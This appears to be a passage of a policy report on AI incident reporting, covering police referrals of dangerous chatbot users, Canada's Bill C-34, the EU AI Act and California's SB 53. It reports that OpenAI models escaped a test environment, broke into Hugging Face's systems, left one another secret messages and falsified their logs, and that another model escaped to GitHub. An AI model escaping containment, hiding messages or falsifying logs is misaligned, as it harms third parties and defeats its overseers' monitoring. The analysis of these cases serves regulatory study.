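| 70% of true, 0.1% of false | 126 | 80 | 61% | 74 |
| 95% of true, 1% of false | 171 | 800 | 18% | 29 |
| 99% of true, 5% of false | 178 | 4,000 | 4% | 22 |

Moving from the first standard to the second adds 45 dangerous users and 720 harmless ones, or 16 harmless users for each dangerous one. Moving from the second to the third adds only seven dangerous users and 3,200 harmless ones, or about 450 for each. A developer deciding whether to lower its threshold should look at these added referrals, because the average for all referrals hides how few of the last ones involve dangerous users.

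Twenty of the missed users never reach a reviewer, so changing the reviewers' standard would not find them. The developer could instead make the software more sensitive. Suppose it then flags 97% of the dangerous users but also 0.1% of the others. Reviewers would receive about 800,000 false flags. At the middle standard, they would refer 184 dangerous users, 13 more than before, and 8,000 harmless ones, so about one referral in 44 would be right.

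That calculation assumes that reviewers stay equally accurate with ten times as much to read. At ten minutes a flag, 80,000 flags would take about eight people a year to review, and 800,000 would take nearly eighty. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it already receives. If extra flags delay or tire the reviewers, a more sensitive detector could cause them to miss people they would otherwise have caught.

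Whether one correct referral in six is good enough depends on how the police respond. If two officers visit and talk to each person, 800 needless visits a year seem acceptable for a chance to stop 171 attackers. If the police held every wrongly reported person for 54 days, as they did the Brazilian farmer, harmless people would spend a total of 118 years in custody.

The invented figures also make the two groups look more distinct than they are. Some people who would never attack anyone have made a criminal threat, and some future attackers have not yet decided to act when a reviewer reads their messages. Even if a prediction is correct, the police may not be able to prevent the attack.

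### Section 51 of Canada's Bill C-34

Canada is considering how much of this to put into law. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for Bill C-34, referred to Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before a parliamentary committee. But the bill would not require a chatbot company to call the police.

Section 51 of Bill C-34 would require a company to ensure that its chatbot immediately interrupts the conversation and directs the user to a suitable crisis service when the user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The crisis service would have to be available at that moment and let the user interact with a human. Like the bill's other duties for chatbots, this one would cover only services that exceed the user threshold or that Cabinet designates.

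This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, since the intention does not have to be credible or imminent. A low threshold makes sense for such a mild response. If the chatbot in the example referred everyone it flagged to a crisis line, it would interrupt 80,000 harmless users, but no employee would have to read what they wrote. However, a person who is determined to kill can close the window, and nobody else will know.

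*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the user's account.

Section 17 of the bill requires the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* also describes these as guidelines. Under section 58, a chatbot company must disclose its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, along with the number of notifications and the agencies that received them. The words "if any" imply that a company could lawfully have no criteria.

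The guidelines would concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Suspecting a risk takes much less evidence than finding an imminent and credible one. If the Commission told companies to report all such content, it could push them towards the bottom row of the table. The Commission could be more selective, because section 18 requires it to consider privacy and freedom of expression.

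The disclosures would provide some of the information missing from OpenAI's figure of 200. But the bill does not require disclosure of what happened after each notification, and the published version of a company's plan must leave out the circumstances to protect investigations. Parliament could improve the bill considerably by having the police tell the Commission, in confidence, how each referral turned out.

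The proposed maximum penalties are C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, with criminal fines of up to C$20 million or 5% for the worst offences (DLA Piper, 2026). A company could face a penalty for ignoring section 51, but apparently not for disregarding the guidelines on notifying the police, which are only recommendations.

None of this is law yet. On 5 December 2026, MediaPolicy.ca reported that the committee studying the bill had one day of public testimony left. The government has a majority, so the minister can largely decide which amendments pass. The Commission does not exist yet. Geist quotes an opposition MP who told the House that, by the government's estimates, it would take 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the regulator and get its first rules or guidance. Guidelines on notifying the police are therefore unlikely before 2028.

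### The case for a legal duty

Some therapists and online services already have similar duties. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Canada and the United States require online services to report child sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026.

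Neither comparison is exact. A therapist has met the patient and can ask questions, while a reviewer has only a transcript. An image of child abuse is itself evidence of a crime, so the person who reports it does not have to predict anything. But both duties rest on the principle that someone who knows of a grave danger to a third party should not be free to ignore it, and that principle applies here too. The people of Tumbler Ridge could not see the conversation, so they could not act on it to protect themselves.

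A better reason for a legal duty is that a developer's incentives change with the news. A company that has never missed an attacker may prefer not to report users, because users dislike the idea that anyone reads their conversations. If it fails to report someone who then commits a shooting, it faces lawsuits and parliamentary hearings. But it risks almost nothing by reporting a harmless person, who may never learn where the police got their information. Without a common standard, companies will probably report too little before a scandal and too much after it.

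If the law fined developers for each attack they failed to report, they would protect themselves by reporting anyone who looked at all suspicious. A safer law would require developers to have a published standard, trained reviewers and a deadline for decisions, and to refer a case to the police once the reviewers conclude that a threat to another person is credible. A developer that followed this procedure and still got a case wrong should not be fined.

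### What an independent reviewer could check

An outside body could examine whether a developer was applying its threshold properly, but not by sampling dismissed flags the way a regulator might sample a lender's refusals. In the example, reviewers dismiss about 79,200 flags, and only nine of those belong to dangerous users. A random sample of 1,000 would have only about one chance in nine of including even one of them, so finding none would be almost no evidence that the developer was catching every dangerous user.

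The outside body would learn more from cases where the developer's own staff disagreed. It could review every case in which a reviewer recommended a referral and someone more senior refused, and overrule the refusal within a day or two. If the allegations in the Californian lawsuit are right, the Tumbler Ridge account would have come before the body twice. The body would read perhaps a few hundred conversations a year, all already read by the developer's staff, so users would lose little additional privacy.

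It should also look at referrals that went ahead, particularly those about threats to the developer itself. A random sample would work well here. If five in six referrals are wrong, a sample of 100 would show this clearly, provided the police shared what they found. It would still be uncertain whether some of the people referred would have attacked if nobody had intervened.

### Privacy, silence and distress

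To find 180 dangerous users in the example, software must scan 800 million people's conversations and employees must read those of 80,000 harmless users. The Pulitzer Center article opens with a woman who felt that she read people's diaries for a living, and the user in Florida used the same word for her conversations with Claude. OpenAI limits what reviewers can see, keeps the material in secure systems and binds reviewers to confidentiality. Those measures reduce the risk of a leak but do not help someone who objects to a stranger reading the conversation at all.

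A legal duty would strengthen this objection. Canada's Charter Statement on the bill lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. The second right protects people from the state, not from a company that chooses to scan its own service. If the law required the company to scan, the scanning would look much more like a warrantless police search of every user.

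Section 12 of Bill C-34 avoids most of this problem by stating that nothing in the Act requires a company to search proactively for harmful content. But if companies had to report only what they happened to notice, they would have a reason not to look, and no rule avoids both problems. Since the large developers already scan for violence, the more modest option is to regulate what they do with the results and require them to tell users plainly, before they start typing, that an employee may read a flagged conversation.

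Such a warning would discourage some people from speaking freely. A teenager might stop asking whether his violent thoughts are normal, and a journalist might avoid asking how past attackers chose their victims. Dangerous users would also see the warning. Suppose half of the 200 moved to another service, or to a model that runs on their own computers. The software would still flag 80,000 harmless people, so their loss of privacy would be the same. Reviewers would still refer 800 harmless people but only about 86 dangerous ones, and the share of correct referrals would fall from one in six to one in ten.

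This objection has limits, because surveillance that careful people can evade may still catch careless ones. Many people who plan violence are careless, and some continue to confide in a chatbot even after its maker has announced that it reports threats. The woman in Florida apparently didn't know that anyone could read her messages, months after OpenAI's practice had become international news.

The most serious objection is that reporting users could harm people in distress. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may describe horrifying thoughts of hurting a child because the thoughts disgust him. Someone with psychosis may believe that a neighbour is poisoning her and write that she will have to defend herself. Both may look dangerous in a transcript, and an unexpected visit from armed police could terrify them or end in violence. If reviewers wrongly referred one in a thousand of the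 roughly half a million ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the police would receive about 500 mistaken reports a week.

This is a good reason to keep mental health experts in the process, as OpenAI does, and to try a crisis service first when the threat to others is doubtful. When the threat is credible, it is a weaker reason to withhold a report, because the neighbour is in danger whether or not the person threatening her is ill. The developer should then include any signs of delusion in its report, so that the police can send someone trained in mental health care with the officers.

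## When an incident must be reported to a regulator

A report to a regulator concerns a failure of the AI system or the company behind it, whereas a police report concerns a user. The regulator can then order a repair, warn other companies that run similar systems, or track how often a kind of failure happens. A needless report wastes some staff time on both sides, but it doesn't send police to anyone's home. The threshold for reporting to a regulator could therefore be well below that for reporting to the police. In California it is in some ways higher, because in most cases developers have to report an incident only after it has killed or injured someone.

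### Four laws and their deadlines

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Similar laws in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. Illinois will also be the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

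| Law | What a company must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A failure of a high-risk system that directly or indirectly leads to (a) a death or serious harm to health, (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, (c) a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or (d) serious harm to property or the environment | Within 15 days of learning of it; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" |
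| California's SB 53 | (1) Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury; (2) harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true; (3) loss of control of a model, causing death or injury; (4) a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, under certain conditions | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
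| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents at large frontier developers | Within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Duties similar to California's | From the start of 2027, with outside audits from 2028 |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft. Suppose an engineer relies on a frontier model's faulty calculation and a bridge collapses, killing 60 people. Enough people died to meet the first condition, but the model did none of the listed things, so its developer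 would not have to report the collapse.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's single deadline with the tiered deadlines in California and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. If a developer discovered a reportable incident at noon on 1 March, New York would require a report by noon on 4 March and California by 16 March. Three days is rarely enough to find a cause, but the EU accepts an incomplete first report and California lets a developer amend one, so an early report can contain only what the developer knows so far. A drawback of tiered deadlines is that staff must work out how dangerous an incident is before they know how long they have to report it.

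California's 24-hour rule for risks to life applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has occurred. If a model escapes its developer's control and is about to hurt someone for the first time, the rule will usually not apply until someone is hurt.

The EU's maximum fine for failing to report an incident is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the EU maximum would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. California's penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if they don't.

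### What the European test leaves open

Article 73 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, and its effect on incident reporting is unclear. One can read Article 73 as already in force, because it covers what a provider does after a failure, not how it designs the system. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and a provider may argue that none of its systems count as high-risk until the high-risk rules apply. A cautious provider would report serious incidents in the meantime.

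The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance, and the Commission published a draft later that year. Law firms such as Freshfields base their interpretations of the four harms on the draft, so final guidance could still change them. The phrase "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure needs explaining. If a faulty controller leaves a city without power for a week and the power then returns, the disruption was, taken literally, reversible. Depending on how the phrase is read, the provider would have two days to report the outage or, unless it also caused one of the other harms, no duty to report it.

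A provider must report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the harm "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. So a provider can't wait until it knows whether the harm would have happened without its system, which it may never find out in a case like a chatbot user's breakdown. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authorities have seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

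Article 55 separately requires companies such as OpenAI, which provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Freshfields notes that the draft guidance doesn't address this duty. A voluntary code of practice fills some of the gap by committing its signatories to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that this commitment covers a model's whole life, including before release.

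It can still be unclear which incidents must be reported. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It wants the authorities to interpret the reporting duty according to its purpose and to give companies more reason to report voluntarily.

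### The Hugging Face intrusion under SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

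OpenAI had not released one of the models, but that is not the explanation. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computation that went into training it, whether or not the public can use it, and the state's reporting form has to ask whether an incident arose from internal use. The explanation lies in the four kinds of incident:

| Kind of critical safety incident | What was present | What was missing |
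|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of weights | No known access to a frontier model's weights | The access itself, and a death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, by models evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Models acting outside their developer's control | A death or injury |
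| Deception of the developer | Agents that faked parts of their own activity logs | Perhaps a "materially increased" catastrophic risk; perhaps a setting outside the excluded kind of test |

The first three kinds clearly do not fit. The escape would have been reportable as a loss of control if it had injured one person.

Deception is harder to rule out because it requires no injury. Mission Local reports that two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated together and found that agents left one another secret messages and falsified some of their logs. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. However, SB 53 excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reads this as excluding the test OpenAI was running. The exclusion seems narrower than that, because "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed the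 test to find out how well its models could hack, which does not obviously make it a test of deception.

The remaining condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". One could argue that it does, because models that can attack a real company and hide some of their activity could do far worse with a different goal, or that it doesn't, because looking for the answers to a test is far from killing 50 people. The statute gives no measure of "materially", so the decision depends first on the developer's judgement and then on the state's. The state gave its answer before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, and on that later evidence the case for a report is at least arguable. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office also considers it unclear whether any of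 the past year's incidents met the threshold.

A report would not have told the state very much. On the form, a company gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and says whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI published more than that, but because it did so voluntarily, it could set limits. METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A legal duty to report would at least have set a deadline for telling the state and given officials a reason to ask about the subjects the investigators had agreed not to examine. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation, which did not require an incident report.

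Hugging Face could have reported the incident, since SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents. But the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, while it only "may" review those from the public. A victim also might not know whose model attacked it. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

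### Why California chose a narrow definition

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This limit makes sense because a broader requirement could produce more reports than regulators can read. Suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million tasks a day and do something the user did not want in one task out of 10,000. If each of those were reportable, the developer would send 1,000 reports a day, or 365,000 a year. An office with twenty analysts, each reading 1,000 reports a year, would read about 5% of them and could easily miss a serious incident.

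The exclusion for tests is also sensible, because a law without it would discourage developers from checking whether their models will deceive them. Such a test has to give the model opportunities to deceive. Without the exclusion, a developer whose model cheated in 3% of 10,000 trials would have to send the state 300 reports, while a competitor that never ran the test would have to send none.

Politics also played a part. An analysis for the California Legislature in September 2025 describes SB 53 as "much narrower" than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, and its approach as "very light-touch". The legislature narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the leading companies met the reporting thresholds when the law passed.

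None of these reasons is very persuasive for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. AI companies disclosed dozens of cases in 2026 in which they lost control of their models, and one official could read dozens of reports in a week. The exclusion for tests could cover what happens inside a test environment and stop applying when a model reaches someone else's computers. A high threshold also doesn't serve the law's aim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and concludes that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A reporting requirement that usually depends on a death or injury will generate very little of that evidence in time to be useful.

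### Proposals to widen the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company supported only after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The incidents OpenAI has in mind involve "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

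This wording would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Because it says "could", it would also cover failed attempts, which is better than waiting for damage. But the definition is too narrow. In another case that OpenAI disclosed in July, a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI's definition would not cover that escape if the post exposed nobody's confidential information, even though containment failed in the same way. A rule that covered any unauthorised escape to an outside network would include both incidents, and a developer could use its own logs to check whether the rule applied.

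The main objection is that the cost of monitoring would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, makes this argument in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI itself says that its new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research, though Kimura accepts that such protections may be necessary as models advance. The objection is sound for monitoring, which needs staff and computing power, but weak for reporting, because a developer that has spent enough to train a model with 10²⁶ operations can afford to file a report.

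Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but that the work was not finished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". His claim is hard to test because SB 1047 was vetoed and no court or agency ever interpreted it. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that these audits and a duty to take precautions could have helped prevent such incidents.

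OpenAI made its request when the legislature's session was almost over, and SB 53 still had its original definitions in December. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for a tougher law, including expanded incident reporting and verified procedures for containing risks. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

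The first bill to follow is Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1, introduced in December. According to Lost Coast Outpost, it would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require developers to disclose loss-of-control incidents. Wiener supports amending the law.

The lower number, which has attracted most of the attention, would not have made the Hugging Face intrusion reportable, because nobody was hurt. SB 53 already covers a loss of control that injures one person, so the new number would mainly add cases where a model helped with a weapon or committed a crime without escaping its developer's control. The duty to disclose loss-of-control incidents is the more important change. Its value will depend on how "loss of control" is defined, since the term could cover both an agent that ignores one instruction and one that breaks into another company.

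### Ten incidents and eight criteria

California discovered the gap in its law by accident. Gomez and colleagues looked for such gaps deliberately, by running a set of reporting criteria on incidents that had already happened. They began with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and other fields such as aviation and finance, and reduced them to eight. An assessor applies these in order:

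1. Did AI play a causal role?
2. Do existing rules exclude the field, as they often do for military systems?
3. Did the event involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights or loss of control, any of which calls for an immediate response?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should count together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 of 5?
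6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Is there permanent damage in one country with effects in others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

For the seventh question, Gomez and colleagues split reversibility into four stages: containing the event, regaining control of the system, repairing the technical damage and then repairing the damage to society. If an agent spreads a false story about a politician, the first three stages might take only an afternoon, but the fourth might never be completed because some voters will go on believing the story.

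The researchers then took ten incidents and asked at which step the criteria would have called for a response, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the facts, for example by changing the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change. There were three possible results:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: countries need to coordinate | Cyber-espionage with Claude Code by a group linked to China; Grok's undressed images; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian campaign of fake news articles; the Pravda network |
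| Alert: share information or offer help | The exposed Moltbook database; the coding agent's post about Scott Shambaugh |
| Discard: no international response | The alleged ricin plot; AI systems that the Israeli military reportedly used to choose targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the police about a future school shooter |

The criteria worked best on sudden events with one clear cause, such as the espionage, but even there the assessors had to use judgement. The study reports that the espionage triggered an immediate response, although the espionage involved neither a weapon of mass destruction nor stolen weights. Presumably the assessors treated the misuse of Claude Code as a loss of control, and another assessor might not have.

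The discarded cases were serious. The ricin plot was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, military systems because they fall outside existing AI rules, and the shooting because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of it. So "discard" is a poor guide to how bad an event was, and a national regulator might still want to hear about it.

The Hugging Face intrusion is a useful extra case because the study assessed regulation as it stood in April, so its criteria could not have been designed around the intrusion. Under the third criterion, loss of control warrants an immediate response even if no one is hurt. The criteria would therefore have called for escalating the intrusion, which California's law did not require anyone to report.

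Ten cases are too few to show how reliable the criteria are. Even a method that is wrong 26% of the time would get ten randomly chosen incidents all right about once in twenty attempts. These incidents weren't random, because the researchers chose them to cover particular dangers. The researchers also designed the criteria and judged the results themselves. The exercise can reveal harms that a law misses, but it can't show how many needless reports the criteria would produce, because it included no minor errors.

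### What a trigger depends on

Gomez and colleagues find more generally that a trigger works only if someone holds the data that would show it has been met and everyone agrees on what the terms mean. Problems with the data or the definitions undermine the trigger, however carefully a legislature has worded it.

A chatbot user might stop taking her medication after the chatbot encourages her to, and end up in hospital. If the developer has the conversation but doesn't know she was admitted, and the hospital has never seen the conversation, a duty to report serious harm to health won't produce a report, even if everyone involved is honest. Lowering a threshold from 50 injuries to one doesn't help if the developer never learns of the injury. By contrast, a duty to report a model's escape depends on records the developer already has, which is another reason to think it is the more useful half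 of Bauer-Kahan's bill.

A second problem is that, before harm occurs, developers are usually the only people who can see the danger, and they have the least reason to report it. Gomez and colleagues see this as a reason to make reporting compulsory. The Hugging Face case is only a partial exception, because OpenAI came forward only after the victim had gone public.

The study identifies four faults in current laws. Three of them came up earlier, in the discussion of scale and of early intervention. The laws apply only after harm is confirmed, assess related incidents one at a time, and require a single event even when the harm is continuous. The first of these faults is why the laws did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. In describing it, the study says that SB 53 covers stolen weights if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage, but that wording comes from the section on whistleblowers.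 The reporting duty leaves out property damage, so it is even narrower than the study suggests, and a theft of weights that led only to a huge financial loss might not be reportable.

A threshold can also be useless to engineers even when lawyers find it clear. To apply the EU's test for fundamental rights, a provider has to list every relevant obligation in EU law, decide what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. A credit agency's logs have no field for infringed rights, but they could record confirmed cases in which the agency attached one person's debts to another. A regulator could then tell agencies to report when the number of such cases passes a set limit.

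California's figures have the opposite weakness. It is easy to check whether 50 people have died, but very few incidents come close to the casualty or damage thresholds. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would fall below both. European banks' numerical limits are equally easy to check and low enough that ordinary failures sometimes reach them.

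### Four cases under both laws

The first case below is invented and minor, the second is the credit-score error described earlier, the third is real, and the last is an invented disaster that should be reportable under both laws.

| Case | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Should a regulator hear about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dental clinic's booking assistant enters a check-up on the wrong day, and the patient rebooks | No. The use is not high-risk and none of the four harms occurred | No. Nobody was hurt and no model escaped control | No |
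| A credit agency's AI agent confuses two people with the same surname, and a bank refuses one of them a loan | Perhaps, within 15 days, if the error breached data protection law | No | Yes, as part of a regular count |
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face's systems | Perhaps, under the separate duty for general-purpose models | No, according to the state | Yes, within days |
| A frontier model that its developer can no longer control disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | Yes. Within 10 days if it is part of a high-risk system; otherwise under the separate duty | Yes. Within 15 days, or 24 hours if other patients are in imminent danger | Yes, at once |

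Both laws handle the easiest cases correctly. They differ most over the credit score, where the EU may require a report about a single refused loan, while California requires none, however many applicants the agency mixes up. A separate report for each mistake would be excessive, because the regulator mainly needs to know roughly how many such mistakes the agency makes each year.

The booking error should not be reported to a regulator, even though it is a real failure. If the assistant handles 200,000 bookings a month for several hundred clinics and gets one in 500 wrong, it makes 400 errors a month, and a receptionist can fix nearly all of them with a phone call. The clinics should tell the developer, which can repair the fault. There would be a case for telling a regulator if the assistant also handled urgent referrals, where the same mistake could delay treatment for a patient who cannot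 safely wait.

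## Choosing who intervenes and how strongly

Once an incident has crossed a threshold, someone has to act. The developer can usually act sooner, but a regulator has wider legal powers. Whoever acts also has to decide how strong the response should be, because a weak one may leave people in danger and a strong one may take a useful system away from people it never harmed.

### The developer and the regulator compared

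| Question | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the event? | Holds the logs and can often look within minutes | Relies on reports, complaints and what happens in public |
| Who can stop it fastest? | Can change or switch off its own system everywhere at once | Needs evidence and a legal power, which can take days or months |
| Who has an interest in staying silent? | Risks lost sales, lawsuits and fines | Has less to lose, unless the event exposes its own mistakes |
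| Who may bind others? | Only its own customers, by contract | Every company the law covers, within its territory |

The developer has less of an advantage in seeing what a system does when it acts in public. Road workers can see a driverless car enter a closed lane, but usually only the user and the developer can see what a chatbot wrote.

A regulator may also lose time working out whether it is in charge. The EU splits enforcement of the AI Act between national authorities and its AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate this division and could delay intervention. They also argue that governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need.

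It makes sense for the developer to stop an event in progress without waiting for permission, and for the regulator to decide when a dangerous system may start again. A developer loses money every day its system is off, so it is a poor judge of whether its own repair is good enough.

The victim may need to act too. Lehane proposes that companies give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security controls their models have bypassed during development or testing, if the models accessed protected systems or information. That organisation can then change its passwords and fix the vulnerability, which neither the developer nor a regulator can do for it.

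### Why a developer may stay silent

A developer's logs are often the best evidence of what went wrong, and they are also evidence against the developer. Let *R* be the cost of disclosing a fault, *F* the cost if someone else exposes it, and *q* the chance of that happening. A developer that cared only about money would disclose the fault when

*q* × *F* > *R*.

If disclosure would cost a developer $30 million in lost business, exposure would cost it $100 million, and the chance of exposure is 10%, then silence is cheaper, at an average cost of $10 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation would raise that average to only $10.1 million. To make disclosure cheaper, the state would need a fine of more than $200 million or a way to raise the chance of exposure above 30%.

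Some companies disclose a good deal voluntarily, but a company that discloses more than its competitors can end up looking worse than they do. Driverless car companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so it is the only company whose crash rate outsiders can calculate and criticise. Requiring every company to report its mileage would remove this disadvantage.

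### What outside audits add

An outside auditor makes it more likely that someone will discover a hidden fault. If a developer has 400 incident files and has wrongly marked 20 of them as minor, an auditor who reads 60 files at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 20. But the auditor cannot sample incidents that the developer never recorded, so the auditor also needs access to the raw logs.

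On 3 December 2026, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That deadline falls a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due, on 31 January. The commitments are voluntary. Illinois will require yearly audits by law, but not until 2028.

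Audits are too slow to stop an event in progress. If incidents happen evenly through the year, a yearly audit finds them an average of six months after they happen. Audits are more useful for checking whether a developer rated its incidents honestly and whether its repairs worked.

An audit's value depends on the auditor's independence. Lehane says OpenAI supports a California bill, AB 1405, that would set registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. Independence is hard to achieve in a field with so few experts. Of the contributors listed in the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are not improper, but an auditor from the same small circle will sometimes be examining a former colleague or a possible employer. Having a regulator assign the auditors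 would help by preventing companies from choosing lenient ones.

### A test of proportionality

EU law must not go further than its aims require. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, explains how this principle of proportionality shaped the Act's levels of regulation. To apply the same idea to a single response, a developer or regulator can ask three questions in order:

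1. Does the measure serve its aim?
2. Would a milder measure do nearly as well?
3. Is the cost justified?

Asking first whether a measure would achieve anything saves work, because if it wouldn't, nobody needs to weigh its drawbacks. The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 may have achieved nothing if other models on sale could do the same thing.

The second question requires people to compare a harsh measure with milder ones, not only with doing nothing. If withdrawing a chatbot would prevent 100 injuries a year at a cost of $50 million, or $500,000 per injury, withdrawal might seem acceptable. But if a filter would prevent 95 of those injuries for $1 million, withdrawal would prevent only five more for another $49 million, or $9.8 million each.

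For the third question, Teichmann borrows a standard from safety engineering, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This means a company keeps reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A precaution may therefore be necessary even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents. But Teichmann notes that the AI Act sets no numerical limit for harms such as bias or lost privacy, so the answer for those harms remains a matter of judgement.

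### Waymo on California's freeways

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV as finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working.

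The order clearly serves its aim, because a car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane.

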